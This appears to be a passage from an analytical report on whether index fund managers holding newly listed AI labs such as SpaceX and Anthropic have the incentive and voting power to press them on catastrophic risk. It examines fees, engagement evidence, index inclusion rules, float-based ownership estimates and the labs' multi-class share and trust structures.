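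For an AI catastrophe, the second advantage disappears. Preventing a crash helps every fund at once and makes no manager look better than its rivals, so a manager gains only the fees on the assets saved, which are proportional to its total fee income. A stock-picking firm with $2 trillion in a broad spread of shares and a 0.4% fee would earn $8 billion a year. It would gain $4 million a year from the same 0.1-point cut, more than the index manager with five times the assets. Holding the whole market gives investors a reason to care about market-wide risk, but it gives the manager much less reason to care if its fees are close to zero.

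Lewellen and Lewellen also compared ordinary investors with activists, meaning those who buy more than 5% of a company and declare that they intend to influence it. Counting their higher fees and their share of profits, activists gained an average of $520,400 a year from a 1% rise in a company's value. But many of their positions were small, and for three-quarters of their holdings the gain was under $74,000. Index managers therefore have more at stake in a typical large holding than many of the investors who do press companies for change. This weakens the claim that index managers do little simply because they have nothing to gain. However, activists usually hope to raise a company's value by several per cent, and unlike index managers, they don't have to worry about offending thousands of other companies.

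They also calculate what shareholders gain when a company takes value from its rivals, dollar for dollar. In industries with two to six listed companies, owning shares in the rivals makes such a move about 30% less valuable to most institutional shareholders and 73% less valuable to the five index-heavy managers. If several frontier labs were listed, index managers would therefore have little reason to want one lab to beat the others. That is not by itself a reason to slow the race between labs, though, and the calculation leaves out any harm to companies outside the industry.

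### What managers do with the incentive

Heath and colleagues examined whether managers behave in line with these incentives. They read the stewardship reports for 2019 to 2023 from eleven managers that name the companies they talk to. Four of the managers were mostly passive and seven were mostly active. They counted any meaningful exchange with a company, by letter, by phone or in person.

The size of the holding mattered more than anything else Heath and colleagues tested. Managers engaged with 3% of the companies in which they held $10 million or less, and with 86% of those in which they held $10 billion or more. They engaged with the company in every one of the 43 largest holdings in the sample. The company's social and environmental rating made no clear difference, and its popularity in internet searches made only a small one. For holdings between the extremes, passive managers engaged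 less often than active managers with holdings of the same size, which Heath and colleagues attribute to passive managers' lower fees.

Once an index manager's stake in a lab reaches $10 billion, it will almost certainly talk to the lab. Heath and colleagues inferred what managers expect such talks to achieve by estimating the benefit that would make their choices worthwhile. At large companies, managers behaved as if a year's engagement raised the company's value by about 0.003%. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, that is some $42 million, which is a good return on a few meetings but a trivial change for the lab. Managers who expected to alter a major decision about risk would presumably expect a bigger effect on the lab's value, whether positive or negative.

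The method assumes that managers engage to raise the value of the company. It estimates what they seem to believe their meetings achieve, which may differ from what the meetings actually achieve. Companies may also have requested some of the meetings themselves. The most important limit here is that the method counts a meeting about executive pay the same as one about a danger to the whole economy.

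Their figures suggest that the fee in the illustration may be too low. They estimate that the four passive managers keep 6.3 cents, in present value, of each dollar they add to their holdings, compared with 20.7 cents for the active managers. The passive estimate is higher than half a cent partly because it averages the fees of all a manager's funds, including the expensive ones. About half of it depends on new money from clients who notice good performance, and preventing a crash wouldn't attract that money. Without it, the manager keeps roughly 3 cents per dollar, or about $150 million of the $5 billion in the example, and needs a 7% chance of success to break even on a $10.7 million campaign, rather than 43%. This calculation still leaves out every private cost of a public fight.

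### The case for index managers

Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The New Titans of Wall Street*, and Kahan and Rock, in *Let Shareholders Be Shareholders*, take a more favourable view of index managers. Kahan and Rock stress size. A manager that votes on the same kinds of question at thousands of companies can work out its position once and apply it everywhere, so an informed vote costs it very little. Its holdings are also so large that even a tiny share of the gain may exceed that cost. Bebchuk and Hirst concede part of this, writing that for a manager as big as any of the three, the spending its own interest justifies "might well be significant in many cases".

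Heath and colleagues found support for half of the argument about size. Among passive managers, those with about 920 more companies in their portfolios paid some $2,000 less per engagement, but managing more money brought no clear saving. A manager is unlikely to save much this way when engaging with an AI lab. The same policy on independent directors can be used at a bank and a supermarket, but a judgment about whether a model is safe to release would be useful at perhaps three companies.

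Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon emphasise competition with active funds. Savers can leave an index fund on any day, and if some companies in the index are badly run, a stock picker who avoids the worst of them will beat it. Index managers therefore have a reason to improve those companies, even though rivals tracking the same index benefit too. This is a good answer to the claim that competition gives index managers no reason to care about stewardship. But competition gives them little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a stock picker who avoided the labs would lose money along with the rest of the market. Before any catastrophe, it could even discourage them from pressing the labs to be cautious, because if caution held back the labs' shares, active funds that had avoided those shares would beat the index.

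Reputation may give managers a stronger reason to act. Index managers want clients and politicians to see them as responsible, and if savers began asking about AI catastrophe, a manager with nothing to say would be embarrassed. That embarrassment doesn't depend on the fee, so the wish to avoid it could prompt action that the earlier calculation rules out. But a manager can satisfy public concern with a published policy and a list of meetings, which cost less than an independent judgment about a lab and are less likely to annoy anyone.

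### Whether managers would know what to ask for

Hamdani, who defended index managers in *The New Titans of Wall Street*, is much more sceptical about their ability to deal with market-wide risk. In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, Goshen and Hamdani (2023) argue that universal owners lack both the incentive and the competence to bring about large cuts in carbon emissions.

They trace the incentive problem to marketing. Managers sell sustainable funds on the promise that investors can do good without giving up any return. A fund that has to keep pace with an ordinary index can't press companies to make real sacrifices, and it can't exclude polluting companies either. In 2022, for example, oil and gas shares rose 57% while the S&P index fell 19%.

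Only some of this carries over to the labs. The manager of an ordinary index fund promises to match the index, not to do good. If the manager persuaded a lab to accept a costly delay, the fund and the index would fall together, and the manager would still have kept its promise. But the temptation to pretend that safety is free does carry over. A manager that wanted to avoid admitting to a trade-off could ask only for changes that cost a lab nothing.

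The point about competence applies more strongly to AI than to carbon. Goshen and Hamdani argue that although climate change threatens the whole market, each company has to cut emissions in its own way, and index managers are not equipped to say how. They chose carbon as an especially promising case for stewardship, since emissions can at least be measured in tonnes. Investors have no comparable measure of how dangerous a lab's next model is. The evidence is in the lab's internal tests, and even its staff may disagree about what the results mean. An index manager could ask governance questions that are fairly easy to check, such as whether outside experts have seen the tests and whether the board can stop a release, but it would struggle to judge whether a particular model should be delayed.

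Goshen and Hamdani add that cutting emissions requires coordination across the economy, which shareholders can't provide. The same is true of AI, since shareholders can't reach every lab. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that universal owners would do more good by lobbying for regulation, and these owners have plenty of experience lobbying on their own behalf. But a manager that lobbied for AI rules would still bear the cost and share the benefit with everyone, and would risk more political backlash than one that held private meetings. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three big managers had seldom commented on proposed federal rules about corporate governance over the previous decade, although those rules concerned companies they owned.

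## Index rules and holdings data: how much of the labs index funds come to own

An index manager's incentive to press a lab grows with the size of its stake in the lab. The firms that publish indexes largely decide that size through their rules about which new listings can join, how soon, and how many of their shares count. Several of these firms changed their rules in the weeks before SpaceX listed.

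### How a new listing joins an index

Nasdaq (2026) shortened the wait to join the Nasdaq-100, effective 1 May. FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell and FTSE Global indexes, announced its own changes on 26 May in *Market Consultation* (2026). MSCI changed nothing because it has had a rule for very large listings since 2007, according to its *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026). Morningstar's US indexes, formerly CRSP, have long added new companies within five trading days, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026). S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered relaxing the S&P 500's rules but decided against it on 4 June.

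| Index | Shortest wait | Size test for early entry | Profit test | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | Total value among the 40 largest members | None | Wait cut from at least three months; 10% minimum float dropped |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | Float worth more than the 500th-largest company ($17.5 billion in May) | None | Previously joined only at quarterly reviews |
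| FTSE Global | 5 trading days | Float worth about $13.5 billion | None | Fast entry already existed; companies now get 12 months to meet float and voting minimums |
| MSCI | 10 trading days | Total value of about $26 billion and float of about $13 billion | None | None |
| Morningstar US | 5 trading days | At least the size of a small-cap company | None | None |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | S&P's minimum for large companies, with float worth at least half of it | Positive net income in the latest quarter and over the latest four combined | None; S&P rejected exceptions for giant companies |

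A saver in Vanguard's total US market fund, which tracks the Morningstar index, can therefore have a stake in a lab within a week of its listing, while a saver in Vanguard's S&P 500 fund may have to wait years.

The new rules apply to very few companies. No listing in the previous five years would have been large enough for Russell's fast entry, according to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026). To qualify under Nasdaq's rules, a company typically needed to be worth more than $100 billion.

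Some investors who responded to Nasdaq's consultation worried that fast entry would give the market too little time to settle on a price, and that index funds would put money into unproven or overvalued companies (Nasdaq, 2026). Davis-Diver (2026), in *Elon Musk Is About to Make Saving for Retirement Even Harder*, made the same complaint about SpaceX, which was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion when Morningstar's analysts valued it at $780 billion. The case for fast entry is that an index of the largest companies is misleading if it leaves some of them out. Both arguments are about whether savers get a fair price and have little to do with stewardship, except that fast entry gives index funds a stake in a lab from its first weeks on the market.

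S&P had proposed halving the 12-month wait and waiving both the profit test and the 10% minimum float for the very largest companies, but it adopted none of these changes for the S&P 500. SpaceX failed three of the index's tests at the time, according to Wealth Professional's *S&P holds firm on profitability and locks SpaceX out of the 500*. S&P did relax the float rule for its total market indexes, so a company that sells less than 10% of its shares can now join those indexes if the shares it sells are worth enough.

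SpaceX can't join the S&P 500 before June 2027, and Anthropic can't join before November 2027. A lack of profits could delay them further. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025. It earned 35 cents a share in the quarter it reported in October, but its net margin, presumably over a longer period, was still minus 8.6%, according to *SpaceX $SPCX Stock Holdings Boosted by King Luther Capital Management Corp* (Edgeman, 2026). Even a company that passes every test needs the approval of S&P's index committee.

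### Float weighting

Most indexes weight companies by free float, so a company that lists only 5% of its shares enters them at 5% of its value, as Yoshimoto and McCarthy explain in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*.

Weighting companies by their freely traded shares makes a large difference to the labs' share of an index. In State Street's *Mega-cap IPOs*, Morgan (2026) calculated that a SpaceX worth $2 trillion would make up about 3% of the Russell 1000 if all its shares traded freely, but only 0.3% with a float of 10%. FTSE Russell estimated 0.11% for a company worth $1.5 trillion with $70 billion of shares on sale. In a simulation for MSCI's *What the SpaceX IPO Means for Investors* (2026), SpaceX made up only 0.58% of the MSCI USA index even with a quarter of its shares in public hands.

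Vanguard published similar estimates for Anthropic a week before the company listed. It expected Anthropic to start at 0.05% to 0.15% of its total US market fund, or $5 to $15 of a $10,000 investment. The range was 0.10% to 0.15% for its world fund and 0.15% to 0.30% for its growth fund. It was much higher, 0.65% to 1.30%, for a fund that holds US companies outside the S&P 500, while the S&P 500 fund would own no Anthropic shares.

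These estimates assumed that the public would hold between $50 billion and $105 billion of Anthropic's shares. The offering came to $93.5 billion, near the top of that range, and by 3 December those shares were worth about $136 billion. So the earlier worked example's assumption that a fund would have 0.1% of its money in one lab is about right for now.

Funds that track a float-weighted index own the same fraction of every company's tradable shares (its float), however small the company's weight in the index. Suppose that the funds have M dollars between them, and that all the tradable shares in the index are worth T. A company whose float is worth F has a weight of F/T, so the funds put M × F/T into it, which buys a fraction M/T of its float. If the funds own a fifth of Apple's tradable shares, they also own a fifth of the tradable shares of a company that makes up 0.01% of the index.

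Index funds will own about the same share of a lab's float as they do of any other company's. Their share of the whole lab will be low because the float is a small part of it. The share price has little effect on these stakes, since a float-weighted fund needs roughly the same number of shares whether they trade at $80 or $120.

The Nasdaq-100, by contrast, normally weights companies by all their listed shares. Under the new rule, a company with a low float counts at no more than three times the value of that float. Nasdaq's Q&A on the changes (2026) gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion that sells 6% of its shares, or $60 billion. The index counts it as $180 billion, which would have given it a weight of about 1% in March 2026. Funds with $600 billion tracking the index would then buy $6 billion of the shares, which is a tenth of the float but only 0.6% of the company.

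### How SpaceX and Anthropic joined

SpaceX listed on 12 June and entered the Russell indexes after the close on 26 June, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). It entered MSCI's indexes on the next trading day, 29 June. Rimes (2026), a data company, had projected that SpaceX would join S&P's total market index around 19 June. SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, 25 days after listing.

Anthropic has to wait slightly longer than SpaceX to join the indexes, although the rules are the same. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave its Russell 1000 entry date as 11 December, after the close, 22 days after listing, compared with 14 for SpaceX. Entry to the Nasdaq-100 follows on 21 December, 32 days after listing.

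The delay arose because Nasdaq ranks a new company at the end of its seventh trading day, which for Anthropic was 30 November, the same day that Nasdaq took its figures for the annual December review. When the two dates coincide, Nasdaq's rules combine the ranking with the review. Had Anthropic listed one day later, it could not have joined the index until at least five trading days after the review took effect. No review delayed entry to the Morningstar and MSCI indexes, and the usual timetables put Anthropic in Morningstar's around 25 November and in MSCI's after the close on 3 December.

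Traders also know these dates and can buy before the index funds do. According to *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026), SpaceX's shares gained 50% by their third day, then fell about 15% in the six sessions after the company joined the Nasdaq-100, as early buyers sold to the index funds. Savers in those funds probably paid more for the shares than they needed to.

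### What the estimates of index buying cover

The published estimates for Anthropic run from $6 billion to more than $19 billion, partly because they cover different funds.

Business Standard reported that Berenberg, a bank, expected purchases to exceed $19 billion in the first month, counting funds that track the Russell 1000, the Nasdaq-100 and other major indexes, such as MSCI's and Morningstar's. Intropic, which analyses index changes, expected passive investors, mainly index funds, to take about 28% of the shares in the offering, or roughly $19 billion. *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* relays this estimate from Reuters, along with analysts' expectation that Anthropic would enter at least six major indexes within 15 trading days. Business Standard gives Intropic's estimate as 29%.

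The $6 billion covers only funds that track the Nasdaq-100, and $4.5 billion of it would come from one fund, Invesco QQQ. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) attributes the $6 billion figure to market estimates that Investing.com cited.

Even for those funds, $6 billion looks low. In Nasdaq's example the trackers buy a tenth of the float, and a tenth of Anthropic's float was worth nearly $14 billion at the price on 3 December. The $6 billion estimate may predate the final terms of the offering. In mid-November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares for up to $64.4 billion, a tenth of which is $6.4 billion. But it sold 1,127 million shares, and the price then rose by almost half.

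The $19 billion estimates also date from before the company enlarged its offering, so they are probably now too low. Intropic's percentage should still be a fair guide, because funds that weight companies by float buy more shares when more are on sale.

### The ownership sum

If index funds take 28% of an offering that amounts to about 6% of Anthropic, they own about 1.7% of the company. If we instead use Intropic's figure of $19 billion, at the offering price of $83 a share, their stake is about 1.3%.

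SpaceX's holdings data allow a rough check. Edgeman reports a market value of $1.90 trillion and a share price of $139.94 on 13 November, which imply about 13.6 billion shares. The company sold about 640 million of them, or 4.7%, in its offering. If index funds took 28% of the shares sold, they would own about 180 million shares, or 1.3% of SpaceX.

State Street held 19.3 million Class A shares in SpaceX, according to EconoTimes' *State Street's SpaceX Position Includes 19.3 Million Class A Shares* (2026). The figure appeared on 13 November, when managers were disclosing their 30 September holdings. That is 0.14% of the company and equal to 3% of the shares in the offering.

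In a typical S&P 500 company, the three largest index managers together own about a fifth of the shares, and State Street holds roughly a fifth to a quarter of that combined stake. If State Street's share of the combined stake were the same at SpaceX, the three would own between 0.6% and 0.7% of the company. The true figure is probably higher, because much of State Street's index money follows the S&P 500, which SpaceX has not joined, while Vanguard runs very large total market funds that already hold it. Smaller index managers would add more, bringing the total to around 1%. That is reasonably close to the estimate of 1.3%, given how rough both figures are.

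State Street's stake was worth about $2.7 billion at the November price. That is roughly a quarter of $10 billion, the stake size at which talks with a company became close to certain in Heath and colleagues' data. All three managers are also likely to hold far less than 5% of the shares, the level at which the rules on passive investor status begin to matter.

### How index ownership could grow

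Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some months after an IPO. SpaceX's lock-ups last between 180 and 366 days, according to FTSE Russell's account of the prospectus, so most end between December 2026 and June 2027. Some insiders could sell earlier. Gwynne Shotwell, the chief operating officer, sold 342,170 shares on 22 September under a prearranged plan. At Anthropic, employees who hold about 15% of the company could sell some of their shares right away, and no lock-up applies to the $26 billion of shares that technology companies bought privately.

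When a lock-up ends, an index can usually count an ordinary investor's shares because the investor is free to sell them, even if they haven't been sold. FTSE Russell and Nasdaq update their float figures at quarterly reviews, and index funds then have to buy more shares. S&P may spread a large increase over several steps to limit the effect on the price.

If index funds kept holding 28% of the float of a lab worth $2 trillion, they would own the following proportions of the company. The last two columns use Morgan's estimate that such a company would make up 3% of the Russell 1000 at full float, and the earlier example of a restraint that costs the lab 20% of its value.

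| Free float | Index funds' share of the lab | Lab's weight in a broad fund | Break-even cut in the chance of a catastrophe that halves the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.7% | 0.18% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0.24 points |
| 40% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.48 points |
| 60% | 17% | 1.8% | 0.72 points |

The 28% will change. Nasdaq-100 funds hold an unusually large part of a small float, and that part shrinks once the float passes a third of the shares. Joining the S&P 500 would bring in a lot of new index money, but funds that hold only companies outside that index would have to sell.

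The table also points to a conflict in the hopeful argument. As the float grows, index funds gain votes, but the lab also becomes a larger share of their clients' portfolios, so the clients lose more when it slows down. For restraint to be worthwhile to them, it has to reduce the risk ten times as much at a 60% float as at a 6% float. That threshold is still far below the one for a founder whose entire wealth is in the lab, so the conflict weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

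Older technology companies suggest how much of the labs index funds might eventually own. Google sold about 7% of its shares when it listed in 2004, a float much like the labs' today, and joined the S&P 500 in 2006. Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012 and joined at the end of 2013. Tesla listed in 2010 but didn't join until 2020, mainly because it hadn't made a steady profit. The three largest index managers now own roughly 15% to 20% of each company.

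SpaceX could get most of the way there quickly, since its last lock-ups end a year after listing. If its float reaches 30% to 55% by the end of 2027, index funds would own roughly 8% to 15% of it. A similar rise at Anthropic is plausible but will probably take longer, because Google and Amazon acquired large stakes before it listed. Index providers often leave such strategic stakes out of the float even when the holder is free to sell. Index funds might own 5% to 12% of Anthropic at the end of 2027. All these figures depend on how many of the insiders' shares the index providers count as float.

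Index ownership could stay lower because founders might not sell and because shares in an unlisted class don't count towards the float. About 7% of SpaceX's listed shares were tradable at launch, according to a news report on the website of Euronext, a stock exchange operator. Those tradable shares were about 4% of the whole company before the underwriters used their option, so around 40% of SpaceX must be in unlisted shares. Unless the owners of those unlisted shares convert and sell them, the float can't go much above 60%, and index ownership can't go much above 17%.

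A lab that keeps losing money would also stay out of the S&P 500, as Tesla did for years. But labs that need a lot of money may sell new shares to the public, which would raise the float even if no insider sold.

### If OpenAI lists

OpenAI would probably start from the same position. If it listed in 2027 at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking from private investors, and sold 6% of its shares, its float would be worth $75 billion. If index funds bought 28% of that float, which is Intropic's figure, they would spend $21 billion and own 1.7% of the company. OpenAI's weight in the Russell 1000 would be about 0.13%, based on scaling down Morgan's April estimate of 0.15% for a float of $85 billion.

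The choice of exchange would affect how much index funds own. Only companies with their main listing on Nasdaq can join the Nasdaq-100, whose funds would account for about ten of the 28 percentage points if Nasdaq's example is representative. If OpenAI listed on the New York Stock Exchange instead, index funds could own closer to 1.1% of it.

The float might also grow more slowly than at SpaceX. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation and Microsoft each held about a quarter of the company. Later funding rounds have reduced those stakes, but if both owners keep most of their remaining shares, the float could stay near half of the company for years. OpenAI could not join the S&P 500 until at least 2028, and then only if it had turned its very large losses into a year of profit.

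### Voting-rights screens

Index providers can also refuse to admit a company whose public shareholders have too few votes. This gives a founder who wants index money a reason to offer a fairer share structure before the company lists.

In March 2017 Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold shares without voting rights to the public. That July, S&P barred new companies with multi-class shares from the S&P 500 and its indexes of medium-sized and small companies. Existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook could stay. S&P dropped the ban in April 2023.

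The ban seems to have done little to change founders' behaviour. Airbnb and Palantir listed in 2020 with multi-class shares, accepted exclusion, and joined the S&P 500 after the ban ended, Airbnb within months. Other companies may have chosen a single class of shares because of the ban, though those cases are harder to identify. But a founder who expects an index provider to drop its ban eventually has little reason to give up control. If the ban had remained, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic could have entered the S&P 500 with its present share structure.

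After its own consultation in 2017, FTSE Russell chose a milder rule, which requires at least 5% of a company's votes to be in public hands. In 2026 it asked investors whether to relax this rule for the largest companies. Opinion was divided, and it kept the minimum, but it agreed to let a new company enter below 5% if the end of its lock-ups is expected to bring it above that level within 12 months. FTSE Russell expected SpaceX to qualify under this exception.

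The 5% rule can exclude a company only in extreme cases. Suppose a founder owns half the shares, with ten votes each, and the other half carry one vote each. The public would need to own about 28% of all the shares to hold 5% of the votes. The company would then pass, even with the founder holding 91% of the votes. At Anthropic, one share carries 50.1% of the general vote, so a 6% float has only about 3% of it, and the company presumably needs the 12 months as well.

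Index funds that followed a stricter screen would own no shares in labs that refused to change their share structures, so they would have no votes to use. With a weak screen, the funds own a growing stake in companies whose founders can outvote them.

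## Prospectuses and charters: what votes and rights the labs' public shareholders have

A company's charter sets out what each share can vote on, which limits what index funds could achieve by voting even if they all agreed. At SpaceX and Anthropic they could achieve very little, because founders hold most of the general vote at both companies, and at Anthropic a trust also picks most of the directors. Multi-class shares have become common, but the two labs' terms limit public shareholders' votes more than most do. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 had multi-class shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

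### SpaceX's two classes of shares

SpaceX sold the public Class A shares, which have one vote each. Its Class B shares, nearly all of which Musk owns, have ten votes each. Sen, Kerber and McGee, who read excerpts of the registration statement for Reuters in May 2026, report that a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities.

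Published figures for Musk's share of the votes run from 79% to 85.1%. The highest comes from the registration statement of 20 May 2026, which put his holdings before the offering at 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, according to investingLive. A filing of 4 May gave him 83.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity. The lower figures may leave out Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares, which already carry votes although he hasn't yet met the conditions for keeping them.

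The offering barely changed Musk's voting power. The May percentages imply that Class B had about 90% of all votes. Adding the roughly 640 million shares that SpaceX sold reduces Musk's share of the votes from 85.1% to about 84%. The buyers of those shares own nearly 5% of the company but have about 1% of the votes. If index funds hold 28% of the shares sold, as estimated earlier, they have less than 0.3% of the votes.

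Musk would keep control even if SpaceX sold many more shares to the public. By the same rough calculation, the company would have to issue about 46 billion new Class A shares, more than three times as many shares as it has now, before he fell below half of the votes. He could also sell about three-quarters of his Class B shares, which would leave him owning around a sixth of the company, and still have a majority of the votes.

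Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, so Class A shareholders have no vote on the matter (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*). Musk's votes also make SpaceX a controlled company, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors on its nominating and pay committees, and it has told investors that it does not plan to have one.

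### Proposals and lawsuits at SpaceX

Shareholders who can't win a vote can still embarrass a company by putting a proposal on the ballot, or they can sue. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which has recently made both harder. Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm that files shareholder proposals, told Reuters that SpaceX's terms close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

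To put a proposal to a vote at SpaceX, a shareholder must own at least $1 million of its shares, or 3% of the company. State Street, whose stake is worth about $2.7 billion, meets that threshold, but many of the small campaigners who write most of the proposals that index managers vote on do not. Texas law also requires the proposer to have held the shares for six months and to solicit support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes, which at SpaceX has to include Musk.

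The ownership threshold for lawsuits would stop even the largest index managers. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, for instance because they ignored a danger that then cost the company money. Texas lets a company reject such suits from anyone with less than 3% of its shares, and SpaceX has adopted that limit. At SpaceX's value on 19 November, a 3% stake was worth about $58 billion. State Street's stake is about a twentieth of that. All the index funds together hold an estimated 1.3% of the company, which is also below the limit.

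Ervine, citing the law professor Ann Lipton, explains that a shareholder who met the threshold would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of the law. A director who carelessly approved a dangerous AI system would probably not be liable.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, SpaceX's prospectus sends most disputes between shareholders and the company to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. A dispute goes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it, only if a court makes a final ruling that it doesn't belong in the Business Court. Press reports concentrated on arbitration, but the blog considers the ban on class actions potentially more important, because it applies in both court and arbitration.

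In a class action, one investor sues for everyone with the same complaint, and they share the legal costs. Without class actions, most small shareholders have no practical way to sue, because someone who lost $500 when a company misled the market won't hire a lawyer to recover it. A big index manager could still afford its own case. If a false statement took 20% off the value of State Street's stake, its clients would lose about $540 million, enough to justify a very expensive lawsuit. But index managers have shown little interest in litigation. Bebchuk and Hirst found that none of the three largest had led any of the major securities class actions they examined.

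Courts may still strike down parts of these terms. Mandatory arbitration for shareholders became practical only in September 2025, when the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its long-standing objection. Consumer Finance Monitor lists eight unresolved legal questions about SpaceX's terms, including whether a ban on class actions is valid when it isn't part of an arbitration agreement. Other labs may not be able to copy SpaceX. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has since barred its companies from requiring arbitration of internal disputes, though federal law may override the Delaware rule.

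### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic divides money, general votes and board seats among five classes of shares. The table gives their terms from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
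| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

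The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Before the listing, a person close to the company put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has around 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could give away almost all of their shares without losing any of the 50.1%, whereas Musk gives up votes at SpaceX whenever he sells Class B shares. Issuing new Class A shares doesn't dilute the Anthropic founders' 50.1% either.

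Suppose shareholders vote on a proposal that Anthropic not release a new model until outside evaluators have approved it. Everyone who bought shares in the offering supports it, and the founders oppose it. Anthropic's valuation at the offering price implies about 18 billion shares. If we assume for this example that a third of them are non-voting Class N shares, 12 billion Class A shares can vote.

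| Voter | Shares | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, through Class F | 1 | 50.1% |
| Founders, through their own Class A shares | 1.7 billion | 7.0% |
| Employees and earlier investors | 9.2 billion | 38.2% |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.1 billion | 4.7% |

Public shareholders hold 4.7% of the votes, of which index funds account for about 1.3 percentage points. If employees and earlier investors side with the founders, the public loses by 95.3% to 4.7%. If they all vote with the public instead, the founders still win by 57.1% to 42.9%. The same is true in an election for any director whom the trust doesn't choose. Anthropic warns investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

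If index funds own 5% to 12% of Anthropic by the end of 2027, as estimated, they would have roughly 4% to 9% of the general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings include two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares owned by charities.

### When the founders' share does not decide

Public shareholders gain influence if the founders disagree. At least four of the seven must agree on how to cast the Class F vote. If they can't, its 50.1% is split in the same proportion as the Class A vote, so Class A shareholders decide the outcome.

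If three founders wanted to delay a model, three opposed the delay and one abstained, the other shareholders could decide the matter. In the example, index funds hold only 2.6% of Class A and the founders hold 14%, so the funds could only tip a close vote. Founders are perhaps most likely to split over a hard safety question, which makes this provision more important than it looks. However, they would know a vote was coming and have a strong incentive to settle their differences first.

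The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. All seven founders were members at the listing, so five would have to leave. That may take decades, though a serious quarrel could make it happen much sooner.

Public shareholders would still not control the board afterwards, because the trust would go on choosing most directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes. Shareholders could elect the remaining directors but might have to win elections in several different years to replace them all.

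By default, Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter change that would harm that class's rights in particular. If Anthropic proposed to take away the one vote attached to each Class A share, Class A holders could block the change despite the founders' 50.1%. This protects the few rights public shareholders already have, but it doesn't let them demand a safety measure.

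The employees' Class E shares are more unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so this power stays with people who work at Anthropic or at least don't work for a rival. Employees who think the company is behaving recklessly may therefore have more formal power than an index manager that holds billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares.

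### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It had four members at the end of October 2026, with a fifth seat vacant. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn 2026), the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks.

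The main power of Anthropic's trustees is to choose four of the seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can also stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they objected to a release, they would mostly have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

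How quickly they use that power also matters. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), records that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so during those months the trust lacked the majority it had a right to.

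The trustees choose their own successors, who serve one-year terms, so neither public shareholders nor the founders elect them. That should make them independent, but they can still develop closer ties to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. The possibility of such a move can make trustees less willing to confront the company, even if none of them plans to make one.

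Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. That may be slightly harsh, since someone who has run a central bank or a large scientific project knows a good deal about acting on uncertain technical advice. But the trustees, like index managers, will probably depend on Anthropic's own staff or outside evaluators to tell them how dangerous a model is.

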